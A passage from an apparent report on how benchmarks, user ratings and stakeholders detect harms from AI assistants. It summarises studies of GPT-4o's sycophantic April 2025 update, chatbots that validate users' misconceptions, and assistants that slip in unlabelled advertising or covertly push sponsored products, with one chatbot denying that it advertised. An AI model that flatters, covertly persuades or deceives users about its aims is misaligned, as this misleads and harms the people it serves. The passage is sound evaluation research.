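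The researchers tested how much such differences matter. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions on eight health and finance themes, including debt and home ownership, and put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each theme, people who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. The researchers kept three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme, and each profile covered 14 facts.

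OpenAI's o3, a language model, then graded the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, where 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. Each grade reflected how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. The model graded the answers once for a generic user and again for each profile.

| Advice | Model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
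| Health | GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The grade without a profile was slightly too harsh for people in secure circumstances and about two points too generous for the most vulnerable.

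Users might close this gap themselves by mentioning their circumstances. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question, collected new answers and graded them in the same way. They started either with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or with those that regular users of language models (100 per theme) said they would be most likely to mention. The two versions gave similar results, partly because the lists overlapped. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same.

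The extra facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, but scores graded with and without the full profile still differed by about one point. Five facts also seems like a lot to expect in a first message, and users may share less when they need help than they say they would in a survey.

The exact scores may be unreliable because Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the grader against human experts. A language model might give almost any advice a lower score when told that the person is poor and ill. But the scores fell as vulnerability rose for all three models in both domains, and the anorexia example shows that at least some of the danger is real.

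No people graded these answers, so the study didn't test human judgement directly. But a person who saw only the question and the answer would have known no more about the user than o3 did without a profile. A psychiatrist would know that some people who ask about getting in shape have had eating disorders, but not whether this person had. A panel of experts that replaced a benchmark but read only anonymous transcripts would therefore still miss much of this harm.

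Benchmark makers can partly fix the problem by writing their own user profiles. That makes testing more laborious, since nine profiles per theme turn 48 questions into 432 cases for each model. Nine invented profiles also can't represent everyone who asks about debt.

### What people did with medical advice

The third limit is that graders can't tell from an assistant's words alone what people will do with them. Finding out requires testing with people. A grader can spot a manipulative sentence without knowing whether it would change anyone's mind, or approve a correct diagnosis that the patient will ignore.

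Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran such a test with another group of researchers (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical scenarios and asked them to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

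The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then had the models advise patients simulated by other language models.

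| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models chose the right action about as often as the fourth group, which didn't use them, but the fourth group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A benchmark score of 94.9% can't measure this difference, because the test includes no comparison between the assistant and what people would otherwise have used.

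The transcripts show two points at which users failed to benefit from what the models knew. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users hadn't described all their symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, users had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% correct.

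Some failures came from the models. In one case, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether an ordinary benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real people, because their success at naming the conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

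The trial's accuracy figures measure outcomes, but only in a limited way, since the illnesses were invented and nobody's health was at stake. The researchers also asked participants for opinions, including how much they trusted language models and whether they would recommend them to family and friends, but the accuracy figures don't depend on those answers. One participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests that some people judged the advice by its tone.

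The three models date from 2024, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. The models alone succeeded at naming conditions 94.9% of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main problem in that task. A better assistant would also have to ask about symptoms that people leave out and make its advice harder to misread.

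### Evaluating at the moment of use

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman want users to evaluate an assistant's output while working on their own tasks. They want this because people can ask a language model for so many different things that no set of test inputs covers the likely ones, and because whether an answer is right often depends on what a particular user needs. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's records to identify chronic conditions, while another wants to check whether a new drug is safe for that patient. A summary that satisfies the first doctor could leave out what the second needs.

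They accept that testing in advance can reveal problems, but argue that good results can't certify that a system will work well in use. They make a partial exception for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summarising notes for one hospital department, where enough testing could justify confidence.

Users need help with this kind of checking because omissions are hard to notice. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest that a program could also summarise what the first summary left out, or group the omitted material for the user to look through. They compare this to a spell checker, which marks doubtful words but leaves the decision to the writer.

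The medical trial gives some reason to doubt the proposal. Its participants also had to judge advice at the moment of use, and they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. But they had only an ordinary chat window, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done with tools designed for checking. The proposal also wouldn't protect the woman's sister, who wasn't in the conversation. And Doshi-Velez and Glassman intend the checking to serve the user, not the developer, so a harm one user catches could still reach the next unless someone collects the reports.

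### What benchmarks do better

Because a benchmark's inputs are fixed, a developer can run the same 1,000 items on two versions of an assistant and see which answers got worse. User ratings of the two versions are harder to compare, because people may have asked each version different questions.

Testing another model also takes little extra work once a benchmark exists. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models using about 1,050 hours of computing on specialised chips, and published their results so that others could build on them. Bean and colleagues needed nearly eight weeks to collect data on three models and ten medical scenarios. A developer that tries many versions of an assistant before each release couldn't run a trial like that on every version.

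Once a benchmark is public, however, its questions can end up in the training data for new models, which may then do well partly from memory. Models have scored significantly lower on newly written questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals. Keeping some questions secret can guard against this.

Some safety benchmarks also appear to measure what they are meant to. Desai and colleagues found that models which did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which researchers designed to expose models that turn down harmless requests. A developer who runs both can tell whether a model has become better at recognising danger or merely refuses more often. A user's thumbs-down on a refusal doesn't show which has happened. Researchers have also used benchmarks to find sycophancy that users did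 not report, and some benchmarks use human judgements as their answer keys.

Benchmarks are most clearly better than user judgements for testing dangers that no user should be exposed to. A tester can ask a model a thousand times for help with making a nerve agent, and no one is harmed if the model complies. No ethical trial could give members of the public such instructions. User ratings would come too late, after someone had received the instructions, and a person who wanted them would have no reason to complain.

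## Harms that users and stakeholders have noticed

People complain when an assistant flatters them or misunderstands their work, and they have sometimes noticed such problems when a developer's tests missed them. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw a few days later. Several groups tried the update and reached different verdicts.

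### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. A model writes answers to a message, several reward signals score the answers, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals concern whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Others concern whether users like the answer.

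For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of what users had told it earlier. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

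A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing an update:

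| Check | What OpenAI examined | What it found in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert testing | The impressions of experienced model designers after long conversations with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing on sycophancy, which no test tracked |
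| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns from a small number of users given the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations are benchmarks, and none tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's own benchmarks therefore missed the problem, though a different benchmark might have found it. The expert testers, by contrast, could react to something nobody had thought to list in advance.

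The testers had noticed that something was wrong, but they had not worked out what it was or how much it mattered. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not name it as the fault in this update. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A model can feel off because of something as minor as too many exclamation marks, which would hardly justify holding back a release.

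The update had done well on the benchmarks and in the A/B test, and the only evidence against it was some testers' unease. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, but later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched user feedback and other signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

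Some human judges noticed a problem, others approved of the update, and the decision-makers sided with the second group. Of the four conditions for detection, handling failed most clearly for the testers. They perceived something, counted it against the model and reported it, but the decision-makers gave their reports less weight than the A/B results.

Unlike most A/B users, the testers also knew the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI describes them as designers who had absorbed it.

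The A/B users may have been right about their own conversations. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, most people had good reason to like it, and the average hid the conversations in which it did damage.

Lambert also explains why the testers' view lost. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and most of those it could measure looked good. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so they find it hard to trust a gut feeling over the numbers. He considers the model's sycophancy a training and evaluation error, though some people he knew suspected it was deliberate.

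OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about this update, but this one case doesn't show how often they raise false alarms. It became public because the update went wrong. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and how often they do affects how much weight their next warning deserves.

### What happened after the release

The public complaints came from the same broad population as the A/B users, but people who complained after the release could explain what they disliked and show others examples. The release also reached far more people than the test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. If one user in 100,000 is annoyed enough to publish a complaint, a test on 50,000 people will probably produce none, while a release to 500 million will produce about 5,000.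 The complaints helped end the problem quickly, but only after OpenAI had exposed all ChatGPT users to it.

In the first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may reduce flattery that people tire of. It would not help the woman who broke with her sister if she were still grateful for the advice a year later, because long-term satisfaction still measures what users like.

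In the fuller account, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would give expert testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other benchmarks and A/B tests. In some cases it planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

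Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether OpenAI announces an update. Later in 2025 it also published the review in which psychiatrists and psychologists graded ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations, the kind of expert judgement it had promised to value. But that review compared the answers of different models and does not show whether a tester's unease can now stop a launch. Unless OpenAI says so, the public can't tell whether it shelved an update because a tester objected or launched one despite an objection.

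### How ChatGPT users spotted flattery

People kept discussing ChatGPT's sycophancy after the rollback. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied these discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched for 73 terms drawn from academic work on sycophancy, collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025, and analysed how people said they had detected the behaviour.

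The most obvious sign was ChatGPT's wording. Users complained that it opened by praising even ordinary questions and exaggerated how clever their ideas were. Many found this irritating rather than harmful. It is also the weakest evidence of a serious problem, because an assistant can praise a business plan and then criticise it thoroughly.

Other users tested ChatGPT on something they already understood. One person who relied on it for a startup deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. This works like a small benchmark, since the user knows beforehand that a good adviser would object. But the user must know enough to recognise a bad idea, and people asking for advice often don't.

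Some users compared ChatGPT with books, search results, earlier versions or competing assistants. They reported that Claude and Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. This difference is worth investigating, although the more critical assistant isn't necessarily more accurate.

Users also noticed that ChatGPT changed its position depending on how they phrased a question. One user described reversals on subjects from dental care to car repairs. Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so a single reversal may be due to chance. The evidence would be stronger if the answer stayed the same whenever the user repeated the same wording and changed only when the user hinted at a different preference.

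A few users pretended to be someone else. The woman who quarrelled with her sister could have posed as her sister to see whether the assistant would take her sister's side too. But she would have had to suspect a problem first, and she had no reason to doubt an answer that made her feel better.

Some of the reported harms were serious. A user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and offered more, which kept the anxiety going. Another gave up a project after realising that their confidence in its success rested on flattery. One user described seeing other people withdraw from friends who were trying to help them, while ChatGPT assured them that they were right to do so. The people affected may have seen these assurances only as support.

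These posts can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful cases there were. Fifty posts about harmful flattery could come from 100 cases or 10,000. The posts leave out people who never noticed they were being flattered and people who noticed but didn't post. Noshin and colleagues also selected posts that contained words associated with sycophancy, so the collection overrepresents people who had a name for the problem.

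Using word lists, the researchers counted about 9.5% of the discussions in the collection as expressing negative feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and about 10% as expressing positive ones. They describe these counts as estimates, not true prevalence, and the percentages refer to discussions, not ChatGPT users. The positive posts still matter because many of their writers had recognised the behaviour and valued it anyway as emotional support.

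The posts also don't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody checked the complaints against the original conversations. A user may call an answer sycophantic even though the assistant agreed because the user was right. People can also misremember. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and said the flattery began after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

Many users who noticed the problem dealt with it themselves. They told ChatGPT to challenge them, skipped over the compliments, switched to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with it. These responses are sensible, but a developer may learn nothing from them. When dissatisfied users leave, the assistant's ratings can even improve. If 60 of 100 raters like an assistant and half of the other 40 leave, its approval rises from 60% to 75% although the assistant has not changed.

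### What technicians know about their work

Workers can test an assistant's advice about their jobs because they know the work, just as the startup owner could test ChatGPT because he or she knew the business. In *It Doesn’t Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues evaluated an AI assistant deployed in a manufacturing setting and involved the people who used it. They conclude that users' knowledge of their own setting made the assessment more nuanced and more accurate about how the assistant performed in practice. A worker can make the complaint in the title immediately, while an outsider might see only a fluent answer.

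Four of the study's six authors also worked on an earlier project that shows in more detail what technicians can contribute. *QA-TOOLBOX* (Manuvinakurike, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes work on an assistant to guide technicians through assembly, disassembly and cleaning. The written manuals for these processes leave out steps that seem like common sense or that workers have devised locally, and a technician may use a different tool from the one the manual names. Test questions written from the manuals alone would have the same gaps.

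The researchers therefore interviewed every technician who did this work at a partner plant and asked what they would want to ask a voice assistant on the job. Their questions covered how to carry out a step, what to do next, whether they had made a mistake, what a word in the instructions referred to, and where an object belonged. Because technicians have little time, the researchers scored answers for conciseness as well as correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the manual. An answer that seems thorough on a general benchmark could be too long to be useful on the factory floor.

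These interviews showed what a test should contain. They uncovered no injuries or ruined products, and the assistant was still in development. The researchers also lost some of the local knowledge when they turned the questions into a public test. To protect the plant's secrets, they replaced the names of tools, objects and actions with placeholders. A language model then wrote similar questions about people assembling toys, which produced a set of more than 200,000. One of these questions is where to store a toy crane. It has the same form as a technician's question, but a good score on it is weak evidence that an assistant knows where anything belongs in a particular plant.

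The project also had both crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) and GPT-4o rate the answers. Two computer scientists and two researchers who study technology in its social setting then said whether they agreed with each rating, without knowing where it came from. They preferred GPT-4o's ratings to the crowd workers' by a margin that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. So being human did not make the crowd workers better judges of a specialised task. But the experts were researchers, not technicians, and the technicians might have disagreed with all of them.

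People on site can also notice problems unrelated to the wording of an answer. *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) describes a different project, which factory managers started to raise production and shorten training. In an early trial, a researcher played the assistant while operators explained how they solved problems. Factory noise interfered with the voice system, headsets became uncomfortable after long use, and the exchanges needed to be shorter. A benchmark of typed questions would have missed these problems, which mainly concern usability, although noise could become a safety problem if an assistant misheard a question about a hazardous step.

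### From user complaints to community tests

Users were finding faults in algorithms before chatbots became common. In 2021, Hong Shen and three colleagues described "everyday auditing", in which communities of users identify harms that AI systems produce. Unlike in a formal audit, nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. People encounter something odd while using a system for their own purposes and can then investigate it together. Manuvinakurike and colleagues see their work as an extension of this practice.

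More recent projects try to turn what communities know into repeatable tests. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), illustrates why this might be needed. In its example, a woman asks a chatbot for help because she wants to stay safe without sending her husband to prison. The chatbot cites a real law and suggests a next step, but it ignores her dilemma and the danger she is in, and it replies in English. CIP believes this answer would pass most benchmarks. The example is not a test result, but anyone who understands why a woman in her position might not go to the police can easily see what the answer leaves out.

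CIP also claims that users are the first to notice when a model doesn't fit their culture or region. That seems likely for language and local customs, since people can tell at once when a phrase sounds foreign. It is less likely for medical facts, such as the correct dose of a drug.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) combines local knowledge with a formal test of health chatbots. Existing benchmarks often have little connection with users' everyday lives, so the researchers worked with civil-society organisations and community members to create an evaluation process called Samiksha. People may forget a forum post about a bad answer within a week, but researchers can put a test question based on it to every new model. The question will still cover only what the participants thought of, so the community needs further chances to object as people's use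 of the chatbot changes.

### Workshops on a contested harm

Stakeholders can also find gaps before anyone writes a test, by examining the definition the test would use. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to erasure, a harm in which speech makes a social group, or what is distinctive about it, disappear from view. The study started from a definition by Corvi and colleagues, which covers speech that disempowers a group by treating people as more alike than they are. Corvi and colleagues had listed 12 patterns, such as denying that a group suffered, claiming that a group doesn't exist or treating two groups as the same.

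The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York City with 23 participants in total. They began by giving examples of erasure without using the word, and asked participants to write down similar cases from their own lives. Participants then proposed definitions, wrote more examples and sorted a list of statements into erasure, other harms and harmless speech. They saw the definition by Corvi and colleagues only after these exercises, and then discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems.

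When people saw the finished definition, they tended to say it looked reasonable, so showing it first could have hidden what they thought was missing. Their own accounts mostly agreed with it. For example, one man who had said he was Taiwanese recalled being told he was Chinese, which fits the existing patterns.

But participants also described harms that the definition covered poorly or not at all. One was failing to credit the people who created something, as when a company sells the Chinese game mahjong as its own invention. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding this to the list. Participants also objected to omissions that made a misleading story the accepted one.

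The definition also leaves out repetition, because it deals with individual statements. In one scenario, an AI system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples when users hadn't said what they wanted. One participant thought writing a single story like this was different from making the same assumption 100 times. A test built on the definition could pass every story and miss the pattern. The participants recognised the harm once the organisers had described the repetition, but a user who asked for one story would have seen nothing unusual.

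Some proposals would broaden the definition of erasure without clearly improving it. Participants said that labels such as "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA" erase people by giving others an excuse not to listen to them. People dismissed this way can lose influence or opportunities, but the labels refer to political or medical views, not to marginalised groups, and the researchers leave open where erasure ends. Avoiding every such label might also make it harder for an assistant to say that a claim about vaccines is false.

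Participants drew some distinctions that a simple test would miss. They regarded a notice for a women-only event as exclusionary but not as erasure. When the notice added that trans women should make their own spaces instead of invading "ours", they called it erasure because it implied that trans women were not women. A program that searched for exclusionary phrases would flag both notices.

The workshops also showed why stakeholders can't replace specialists. Participants gave no examples of six of the 12 patterns in the original list, including threats to exclude a group and refusals to accommodate it, though they agreed that these were erasure when they saw them. A test based only on their examples would have missed half of the list. The original list was also incomplete, because it didn't include the failure to give credit.

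Different participants might have found different gaps. Seventeen of the 23 were aged 25 to 34, about half used AI professionally, and the group leaned politically liberal. One of the researchers, who had also helped write the original definition, checked whether apparent gaps were real but did not code the transcripts. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a test, so it is unknown whether the revised definition would find more harmful answers, or how many harmless ones it would flag.

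### Why people could notice these harms

In nearly all of these cases, the fault was visible in the exchange itself or in the conditions in which people used the assistant. The person judging also had something to compare it with. OpenAI's testers knew the Model Spec, the startup owner knew that the business ideas were bad, the technicians knew which questions came up in their work, and the man from Taiwan could recognise a mistake about his own identity. The love stories are the exception. Their fault appeared only across many answers, and the participants could judge it only because the organisers told them about the other answers.

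## Harms that the person judging cannot see

An answer can look good to the person rating it and still do harm. The user may not know enough to spot a mistake, or may not know why the assistant recommended something. The harm may appear months later, fall on someone else, or be so rare that hardly anyone encounters it. Detection first requires that the person perceive the harm, and in all these cases they may not.

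### Errors beyond the judge's knowledge

Novices ask for help partly because they can't tell good advice from bad, which makes it hard for them to rate the help they get. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The researchers planted four errors in each of two programs that trained a model to make predictions, such as which citizens had high incomes. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each program, one with help from a sycophantic chatbot and the other with help from a chatbot that corrected mistaken beliefs. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

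Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and scored almost the same on a standard benchmark of computer science questions. But students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their model's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students often proposed a fix for a problem that the program didn't have, and the sycophantic chatbot helped them write it. This kind of unhelpful reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

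The students' ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. In interviews afterwards, seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy. Five had noticed other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 had noticed none.

The students did notice some of the effects. They could see their model's scores as they worked, and after using the corrective chatbot they gave higher ratings for improvement and said it had helped them consider more alternatives. But some blamed themselves for what went wrong with the sycophantic chatbot. One thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended. These students failed to count a bad result against the chatbot even though they had noticed it.

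One student made the opposite mistake, wrongly believing that the model wasn't overfitting (memorising its training examples instead of learning a general pattern). The corrective chatbot said that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. A developer who treated that rating as a sign of a problem would have investigated a correct answer.

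Twenty-four students are too few to show that the two chatbots were equally well liked. The sessions were short, and some students recalled differences only when the interviewer pressed them, so people who use an assistant for months might notice more. Bo and colleagues also encouraged students to state their own theories, which may have given the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with than usual. The researchers could, however, find the fault by putting 80 questions containing misconceptions to both chatbots. GPT-4o judged the sycophantic chatbot's answer more validating 90% of the time and the corrective chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time. A benchmark written for this particular harm thus detected a problem that a general benchmark and most of the students had missed.

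Even an attentive reader may find little evidence of sycophancy in a single answer. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model had a firm opinion. In new conversations, the user then stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. Depending on the model, 5% to 56% of answers switched to the user's side.

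The researchers trained programs to recognise the switched answers from their text alone. The best type of program averaged 70 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The task may have been harder than it would be in practice, because the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference. But users, like these programs, normally see only one of the two answers.

### Concealed influence

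An assistant's answers can also serve an undisclosed purpose, either the assistant's or its owner's. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers. They recruited 179 people on the pretext of studying the chatbot's personality and gave them tasks such as making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter. Participants got either no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements in answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The researchers tested all three versions with both GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

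With GPT-4o, participants who got unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than those who got none. In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled, but GPT-4o with labelled advertisements still scored higher on helpfulness and credibility than GPT-4o without advertisements. This may be because about half of the people who got the label said they hadn't noticed it. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

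Participants were much more critical once the researchers asked them directly about advertising in chatbots. Many called it manipulative or intrusive, and one complained that the chatbot had denied advertising for pay. So their ratings conflicted with their acceptability judgements, and they could only judge whether the advertising was acceptable if they knew it was happening.

Most of the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues ran also missed the advertising. On four of six tests of subjects such as reading and maths, GPT-4o-mini did about as well with advertisements as without, and on the other two it lost between two and three points. But on another benchmark, GPT-4o graded whole conversations and gave the version with advertisements lower scores in every category, although people had preferred that kind of answer. The comparison with people's preferences is loose, because the benchmark tested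 a smaller model on different tasks, and a low grade doesn't show that advertising was the cause.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they thought. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

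Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
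| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and a label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot argued for sponsored books without a label, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but it still roughly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with chance. Every group that used a chatbot was more satisfied than the group that used the search page, so a company that compared only satisfaction scores would have preferred any of the chatbots to the search page, including the one that hid its aim.

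How much harm this did is debatable. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. People in the persuasion groups turned down a dollar to keep their book about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had wanted it still did. But a real sponsor may pay to promote a product because it is overpriced or doesn't sell on its merits.

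High ratings don't prove that an assistant has influenced anyone, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. In both experiments, the researchers had to look at people's choices to measure the assistant's influence.

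Advertising in assistants has become a large business since the 2024 experiment. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, the advertisements are labelled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI has said it won't show them in conversations about health, mental health or politics. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, over 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which had reached 89 countries. These advertisements are much easier to recognise than the ones in the experiments. OpenAI has also promised that they will not influence the answers, but a user who sees one answer cannot check that.

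### Harm that comes later

People usually rate an answer before they have acted on it, and they rate an assistant before they know how months of use will affect them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. The warm versions made jokes, talked about themselves and claimed to have feelings. A representative sample of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

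Participants in the four-week trial rated every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, as ratings fell for the warm versions and rose for the cold ones. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions after a month.

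As a measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. The warm versions made them sadder, by about six points on average, and this sadness grew over the month even though participants felt less and less understood. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health.

These results are a reason for caution, but they don't prove a delayed harm. The absence of a benefit isn't a harm, and a month may be too short for harm to appear. Sadness increased mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and many people are a little sad when something they are used to ends. Participants reported these feelings themselves, so they could perceive them by then, but they couldn't foresee them in the first session, when their ratings were most enthusiastic.

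Effects on other parts of people's lives are even harder to capture in a rating. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A rating given at the end of the conversation can record only how they expected the advice to turn out. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that sycophantic AI makes human interaction less satisfying over time. If so, a user may come to find time with friends less satisfying, and may even rate the assistant more highly by comparison, without suspecting that it contributed to the change.

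### Harm to people outside the conversation

The woman's sister was worse off because of a conversation she never saw. An AI agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks on other computer systems, can also harm people who never see what it does and have no connection with the user.

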